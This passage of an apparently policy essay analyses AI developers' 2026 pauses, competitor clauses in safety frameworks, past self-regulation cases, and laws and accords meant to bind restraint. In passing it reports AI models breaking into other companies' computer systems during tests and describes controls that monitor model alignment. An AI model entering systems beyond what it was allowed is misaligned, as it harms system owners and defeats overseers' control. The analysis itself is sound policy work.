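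Amodei's mechanism is therefore coherent, but he doesn't measure how large its effect is. It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival can easily publish a safety report to impress recruits, but delaying a release by several months may lose it more than the recruits it would attract are worth. thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so the companies they reject could overestimate how much candidates care about those practices. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real". His call for laws on the pace of development suggests that he doesn't think *b* is large enough to slow the industry by itself.

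Independent audits could make *b* larger. Customers and recruits can reward a careful company only if they can tell it apart from one that only claims to be careful, and most can't examine a model or its developer's records themselves.

The main objection to the race to the top is that a safety-minded leader also speeds up the field. Amodei concedes this, writing that a company can pull its rivals towards better practices more strongly if it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi argues that by racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to set an example, Anthropic encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to race. Since Amodei says the example still works to some extent from behind, thezvi sees less need for Anthropic to be in front.

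In Gan's model, adding a third lab to a race between two raises each lab's research share from 11% to 50%, and the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. But the third lab is as eager to win as the others and no safer. A company that develops better safeguards and publishes them could offset some of the added risk, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the outcome depends entirely on how careful the winner is. To settle the argument in Anthropic's case, one would need to know how much the company sped up the arrival of dangerous models and how much safer it made its rivals. Amodei's essays estimate neither. The objection is strongest against using safety as a reason to push the frontier forward, since a company can publish its safety methods without releasing the strongest model.

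### Unequal leads, shared harm and states

The simple game treats the two companies as equals, but a company with a long lead can wait without losing first place. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to full safety. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more gives full safety. Narrowing the gap between leaders can therefore be dangerous even if no new company enters. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Such a promise would in effect widen the leader's lead.

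A leader may also be able to try restraint without losing much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small head start slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both do better than by racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's total payoff is only about 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed (0.3396 against 0.3448). The parameters are invented, though, and the leader would lose more if safety were already far behind. How rivals respond when a leader actually slows has to be judged from the historical record.

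The game also leaves out harm to the companies themselves. Whether a company would hold back because shipping could destroy it depends on how much its own decision adds to the danger. Suppose the first release, by either company, creates a risk that lowers each company's payoff by *k* on average, and a second release adds no more risk. A company that ships alone gets 4 − *k* and its rival gets −*k*. If both ship, each gets 2 − *k*. When *k* exceeds 1, a company will hold if its rival does. But if its rival ships, shipping is still better by 2, no matter how large *k* is, because the company faces the same danger either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument, that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison each competitor makes when deciding whether to move first.

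If each release instead adds its own danger, each company gets 2 − 2*k* when both ship, and holding is always best once *k* exceeds 2. Harm that falls only on the company that ships, such as a lawsuit after its model breaks into someone else's computers, discourages release even more directly because it acts as a penalty. Fear of catastrophe is therefore more likely to restrain a company that believes its own model would make matters worse than one that expects a rival to release something just as dangerous soon.

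A government can fine a company, but no authority has the same power over two rival governments, so *p* may be close to zero between them. A government may also make holding less attractive to its own companies by treating second place as a defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A law that makes holding the best choice for every company in one country can then fail, because the government enforcing it sees a foreign competitor as the lone shipper and its own companies as lone holders.

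## What rivals did when a company held back

When one AI developer holds back, its rivals may do the same, either because they trust it to keep holding back or because customers and recruits come to expect restraint. They may instead use the delay to catch up. Game theory allows for either response. Most large developers address in their safety frameworks how rivals' behaviour affects their own, and the pauses of 2026 give some evidence of what they do in practice.

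### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to what rivals do. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." The clause in the framework itself also covers a dangerous system that a rival has developed but not released.

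OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards for the type of ability concerned, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a careless rival's level, but how far it can lower them still depends on the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be more protective.

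The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because the more harm a rival's model already makes possible, the less OpenAI's model adds. The clause covers safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. The argument is fair for misuse, since an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, but it is poor for misalignment, because a rival's carelessness doesn't stop OpenAI's own agents from breaking into somebody's computers.

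Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not have to announce that this comparison influenced an approval, so a rival's careless release could lower OpenAI's standards without anyone outside the company noticing.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. However, OpenAI's 1 September announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level still linked to the 2025 update. There is no public sign that the company has removed the clause or ever used it. In August it added safeguards while its rivals kept releasing models, whereas the clause permits loosening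 them.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, made a stricter promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what rivals did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of competitors from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the more ambitious set "unilaterally." An appendix contains the promises that depend on competitors.

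| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
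| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model, in the February version, is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

Anthropic promises to delay if it is well ahead, or if all its serious competitors are careful. It makes no such promise if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, the situation in which a race is most dangerous. It also does not define "soon" or "significant lead". Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

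Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

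This is a reasonable argument against promising to pause for as long as safety requires, because a company that stopped for two years would have an obsolete model to study and little influence over anyone. It is much less convincing against a delay of several weeks, because a developer gives up relatively little capability by waiting that long. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time and dropped only the open-ended one.

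Critics were also unhappy that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise others had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi sees the change as a matter of trust because the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Some critics recalled that Anthropic employees had assured them the old policy was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

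Karnofsky has a point that a company should be able to correct a bad policy, and it is better to do so openly than to break the policy later. But the old pledge was useful largely because it would hold under competitive pressure. A rival deciding whether to hold back has less reason now to count on Anthropic doing the same.

Version 3.0 makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks from other companies' models, it must explain the comparison in its risk report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

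In April, Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and by July the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. In July, Anthropic also revised the threshold for a highly capable model so that it would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. This makes the two promises to delay less likely to ever apply.

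Six weeks after it dropped its old pledge, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and it paused some of its work in the summer and again in November. So it still showed restraint without the pledge. But these measures were all short or limited, and the pledge would have mattered most if safety had required a long and expensive halt.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties the company's restraint to its rivals' more loosely than OpenAI's framework does. Google argues that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them. It presents these as recommendations to the industry and notes that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has developed or released something dangerous, whereas Google can cite the absence of similar rules at other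 companies.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, in effect has a competitor clause. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack with catastrophic results and the company could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model could already enable the same attack, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it, so one careless open-weight release might remove Meta's reason to stop.

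xAI relied on test scores in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests on dangerous subjects and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. An outsider can check a score much more easily than a "strong argument" for safety. But a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, in effect, Meta all make some of their restraint depend on what other developers do. If each waits for the others, these promises don't oblige any of them to hold back first. A developer that has made no promises, perhaps in another country, can also give all four a reason to relax theirs.

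### What rivals released

The table lists the main cases in which a developer held back in 2026 and the notable models that came out in the eight weeks after each. Where a case has two dates, the period runs from the first date to eight weeks after the second. Some models are listed more than once because the periods overlap, and many smaller releases are left out. The August dates for Meta, xAI and DeepSeek come from the Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac and Bloomberg.

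| Who held back | What other developers released | What the same company released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (7 April) | Meta: Muse Spark (8 April). OpenAI: GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations (announced 2 June) |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (7 August) and announces its RL pause (18 August) | Meta: Muse Glimmer (10 August). xAI: Grok 4.6 (12 August). DeepSeek: experimental V4 Flash (21 August). Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September). Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini 4 Argon for selected users (30 September) | GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September), updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna (7 October) |
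| Anthropic reports pauses in cyber evaluations and risky RL (31 August) | Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI stops frontier training (20 September) and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Anthropic: Opus 5.5, version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos (9 November). Google: Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (November), Neon (18 November) | Updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber (5 November) |
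| Anthropic delays pretraining (30 November) | Too early to judge, since the eight weeks end on 25 January 2027 | Too early to judge |

The dates of OpenAI's autumn models are those in OpenAI's *Safety* news listing. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the date is that of its system card.

Google is the best candidate for a rival that took advantage of a pause, because its autumn releases came soon after OpenAI's broadest halt. Press accounts describe a run of Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November, and Google's own announcements confirm the later part. Carbon became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and Neon followed on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists both models and Hydrogen.

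The mid-October date is more doubtful. It seems to come from Argon, which Google announced on 30 September with restricted access. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Update* (2026) described Argon as only four weeks old when Neon replaced it, which would mean a release around 21 October. NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) says Google released it to consumers and businesses before Carbon. But according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon*, Argon was still open only to a limited number of organisations in November. Google may have widened access in October without opening it to everyone, or some of these outlets may be wrong. Google did release two strong models to paying users within nine days in November, and a free one, Hydrogen, at about the same time.

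None of the earlier cases led to an industry-wide lull in releases. Even the companies that held back kept releasing models. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks after the news that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic launched two models within about three weeks of reporting its summer pauses. If a developer that pauses still releases new products, its rivals gain less from the pause and its customers have little reason to leave.

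Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post that the company's September halt came "at a real competitive cost" (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The claim is plausible, but they had an interest in making it, because they were arguing for shared rules that would stop cautious developers from falling behind.

### Why the timing proves little

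Meta launched Muse Spark the day after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Nobody can build a frontier model in a day, so Meta must have planned the launch before then. Even when the gap is longer, it is hard to tell whether a launch was a response, because a model that appears six weeks after a rival's pause may have been in preparation for months.

OpenAI's September halt can't have been the reason Google started the Gemini 4 project. The head of Google DeepMind said at an event on Wednesday 23 September that the model was nearing release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. That was three days after the incident that led to the halt, but before the press reported the halt. Google could still have changed the release date of a particular Gemini 4 model afterwards.

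Rivals also release models so often that some releases will follow any event. Suppose they together release a notable model every two weeks on average, at random times. That is slower than the pace in the August row of the table. The chance of no release in an eight-week period is then under 2% (e⁻⁴). Showing that rivals speed up when a company pauses would require finding more releases than usual after pauses, and there have been too few separate pauses for a reliable comparison.

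A pause at one company and a launch at another can both result from the general progress of the field. OpenAI restricted Astra because the model was unusually capable, and developers that are only months apart tend to reach new abilities at around the same time.

Rivals may not know how long a pause lasts. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but the public did not learn this until 23 October. For those three weeks, a competitor without inside information had reason to think OpenAI was still paused. If any rival rushed in October, it was probably responding to a pause that had already ended.

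The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June avoids some of these problems. The US government chose the date, so it didn't depend on Anthropic's schedule or its rivals'. But the suspension lasted 18 days, which is a short time for a competitor to change its plans, and other developers may have worried that the government would act against them next. Better evidence would come from rivals' internal schedules from before and after a pause was announced, which would show whether a company moved a launch forward or cut its safety tests after hearing about it.

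The same doubts apply to the claim that the pauses slowed rivals. Rivals kept releasing models, but some might have released them sooner if OpenAI and Anthropic had never paused. The table rules out a large, immediate slowdown across the industry, but not a small one.

### What rivals copied

The clearest case of imitation is Altman's express promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. The promise is much better evidence that Anthropic's commitment caused OpenAI's than the order of events alone. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the episode a rare moment of agreement between major AI developers. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei had proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments work with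 authoritarian ones where possible.

OpenAI did not sign agreements until 16 November, 65 days after the essay, and the agreements give evaluators less access than an employee has. Still, four outside groups have access to OpenAI that they might not have had otherwise. Anthropic's example influenced its closest rival, even though OpenAI's agreements fell short of what was promised.

Google has adopted a form of staged release that Anthropic and OpenAI used earlier. Its Fairwind Program gave a limited group of cyber defenders access to Carbon on 28 October, 13 days before the public release. NewsBricks reports that Google used the time to gather feedback and strengthen the model's safety measures. Neon, launched in the same month, had the same protections as Carbon, and its cyber version stayed inside the programme. Google may have copied its rivals, or it may have arrived at the practice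 independently because its models had similarly dangerous cyber abilities. Either way, Google was still releasing models quickly while restricting their riskiest functions, which suggests that staged release can spread through the industry without slowing it.

In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the company's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. Meta had delayed the model before he answered Amodei's call, so the essay can't have caused the delay. OpenAI's pause in August might have contributed, but Meta also had its own reasons, since Muse had reached another company's systems during a test. Zuckerberg used the delay as evidence that companies already hold back when they need to. If he is right, one company's restraint can make a general slowdown look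 less necessary.

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI can support the idea of restraint in this way without postponing anything.

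Rivals have therefore been much more willing to copy procedures than delays. Outside evaluators and limited previews take some resources, but a company can use them and still launch on time. This is roughly what one would expect if recruits and customers modestly reward good conduct, enough to justify bringing in evaluators but probably not enough to make up for losing a lead.

### How well companies keep their promises

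In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

| Measure | Score |
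|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The average was 17%, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. Secrecy may explain some of the zeros, because companies have good reason not to publish every detail of their defences, and the method gives credit only for work that outsiders can see. The scores are best read as a measure of how much the public can confirm. The public could confirm little of what companies promised about security, although a thief who stole the weights could avoid most of a developer's other safeguards.

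The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more definite. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20, and METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its 2025 review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That is 60%, even though the commitment required only writing and publishing a document. The count also doesn't show whether companies follow their frameworks. thezvi similarly thinks a company like xAI or Meta could game risk reports if it wanted to, because it is hard to specify in advance what makes one honest.

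Given these results, a developer that holds back because its rivals have signed a voluntary commitment should expect some of them to do only part of what they promised. Such commitments may still be useful, since OpenAI scored well and the companies might have disclosed even less without them.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had the same problem on a larger scale in 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The main American trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. Companies had to take part to remain members.

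King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 at about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They found no evidence that members improved faster than firms outside the association, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because firms can join for the reputation and do little.

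One weakness of this comparison is that firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways that made improvement harder. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9%, at a time when plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year. Neither study found the benefit that the industry claimed, although they used different methods.

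Pollution was also falling among non-members, so an observer who looked only at members could have wrongly concluded that the programme worked. If AI developers that sign an accord have better safeguards a year later, one likewise needs to know how much developers outside it improved before crediting the accord.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Voluntary restraint worked much better among molecular biologists in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create bacteria that spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses.

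The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments and a continued ban on the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976. No breach of the moratorium is known, though nobody inspected laboratories.

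| | Responsible Care | Recombinant-DNA moratorium | AI pauses of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants gave up | Money and effort, across their whole business | Two types of experiment | Some training, tests and releases |
| How long it lasted | Indefinitely | About seven months | Days to months |
| Who took part | Competing companies | Mostly academic scientists | One company at a time |
| What a defector gained | Lower costs | Priority in publishing | A lead in a very large market |
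| How others would find out | With difficulty, from pollution data | From the defector's own publications | Perhaps never, if the model stays internal |

The biologists could detect violations more easily than AI developers can. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the results, and publishing them would have revealed the breach. An AI developer can benefit from a secret model for months by using it in its own research.

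The scientists also had less at stake. They expected to resume within a year, they knew a meeting would set the terms, and most depended on public funders that could refuse their next grant. The AI pauses are short and fairly narrow, like the moratorium, but commercially they are closer to Responsible Care, because companies with investors and customers are competing for the same market. They are also weaker than both older cases in one respect, because each company has paused alone, without an agreement that its rivals would do the same.

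Biologists also soon came under commercial pressure. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, which could lead to a valuable drug. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the experiment with approved material, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

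## How restraint can be made binding on every developer

A developer that holds back alone can't make its rivals do the same, and so far they have copied its procedures more readily than its delays. An agreement or a law can oblige them to hold back, but how much it restrains them depends on which companies it covers, what they must do before training or releasing a model, who checks compliance, what the penalties are and whether anyone can block a model. The table compares one joint promise, the main laws and three proposals on these points. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model, a rough measure of its scale.

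| Instrument | Whom it covers | Duty before training or release | Who checks | Penalty | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | None tied to a stage | An auditor each company hires, and its board | None | None |
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue over $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure only | The state | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
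| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mainly auditors | None | The state vets auditors | None for a developer that skips an audit | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Disclosure only | The state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure; a yearly audit from 2028, not tied to a release | An independent auditor | Civil penalties | None |
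| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Risk assessment; under the code, usually an outside evaluation before release | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| US House draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Disclosure; an audit every six months, not tied to a release | Licensed auditors | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not among its main terms |
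| Amodei's proposal | Frontier companies | Risk assessment and testing, including before internal use | An agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified | Yes, including training and internal use |
| OpenAI's proposal | Developers that agree to it | Proof of safeguards before passing each capability threshold | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### The White House Accord

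Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI of every kind.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
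2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer addresses the summer's break-ins, and the fourth lets auditors reach people who can overrule management. But the Accord does not require a company to wait for an auditor's opinion before it trains or releases anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed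 by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for their next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

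These dates let outsiders check whether a company has done what it agreed to, such as having an auditor on 1 January. However, an auditor hired in December may have to wait a month for the standards it will use to judge the company. Each company also sets its own minimum, unless the signatories use their regular meetings to agree on a common one.

### Agreeing to pause together

Alaga and Schuett proposed a stronger sort of joint promise in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, a dangerous test result at one developer stops related work at all of them:

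1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses specified research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. They analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

If the scheme had existed in August 2026, Anthropic and Google might have paused similar work when OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI would then have fallen little behind them by being careful. The paper considers four ways to set up the scheme: public pressure, a formal agreement, a single auditor shared by several developers, or a law.

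False alarms do more harm under this scheme, because one mistaken result stops several companies. A company that is behind might welcome a pause that holds back the leader, which is a reason to have outsiders confirm the result. Rivals also learn from the third step that a new capability is possible, though they may not need to know how the model achieved it.

An agreement between AI developers to slow down together could break US competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it thought price competition would lead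 to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

Four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) on similar grounds on 18 September. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that their complaint dates most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company doing so by itself.

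Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, especially since the companies kept releasing models. But the suit could still discourage cooperation. A real agreement to pause would give the next plaintiff a much stronger case, and private plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can recover three times their damages.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

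American competition law probably allows AI developers to discuss safety problems with each other. In 2014 the competition authorities stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, and the same reasoning should cover jailbreaks and flaws in sandboxes. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

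Developers that want to pause together could first ask the Department of Justice for a business review, which states whether the department would challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A law that requires every developer to pause under the same conditions avoids most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with its rivals.

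### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

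The law supports restraint most by allowing fines for developers that break their own frameworks. If a company's framework promises to delay a model until certain safeguards are ready, that promise becomes enforceable. But the company writes the framework, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

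California's SB 813 and AB 1405 create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Validation makes it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified friend as its auditor and gives other states a pool of auditors to draw on, but it does not require a developer to hire an auditor.

New York's RAISE Act will require disclosures much like California's, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text negotiated by the governor omits that rule, which came closer than anything else in these state laws to a power to stop a release.

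Illinois goes furthest on audits. From 2028, SB 315 requires a yearly outside audit, even of developers that would never have invited one. But yearly audits can miss a model entirely if a developer trains, uses and replaces it between two of them. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 alone. The law would restrain releases more if it also required a new check whenever a model crossed a capability threshold.

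The maximum fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The deterrent is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in two, the expected cost is $500,000, far less than the value of releasing a frontier model a month early. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and bad publicity may hurt more, but these laws are much better at informing the public than at making a reluctant developer wait.

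### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act reaches any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for such models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These rules apply even if the provider publishes the model's weights.

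The Act itself does not require an independent audit before release, but a code of practice, published in 2025 as one way to comply, comes close to requiring one. A company that follows the code sends the AI Office a report on the model's safety, normally before putting the model on the market, and has both its own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the rule most when many models need testing.

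The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and at €50 billion the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Act is the only law in the table that lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market.

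The EU AI Act has a large gap before release, because its duties apply mainly once a developer places a model on the EU market. A developer could use a model in its own research for months before the Act had much effect. An open-weight model is also difficult to recall after thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Congress and pre-emption

In early December 2026, no US federal law required frontier models to be audited or let an agency block them, and the main proposals were still drafts or bills. The central dispute has been over pre-emption, which is whether a federal law should override state laws on the same subject.

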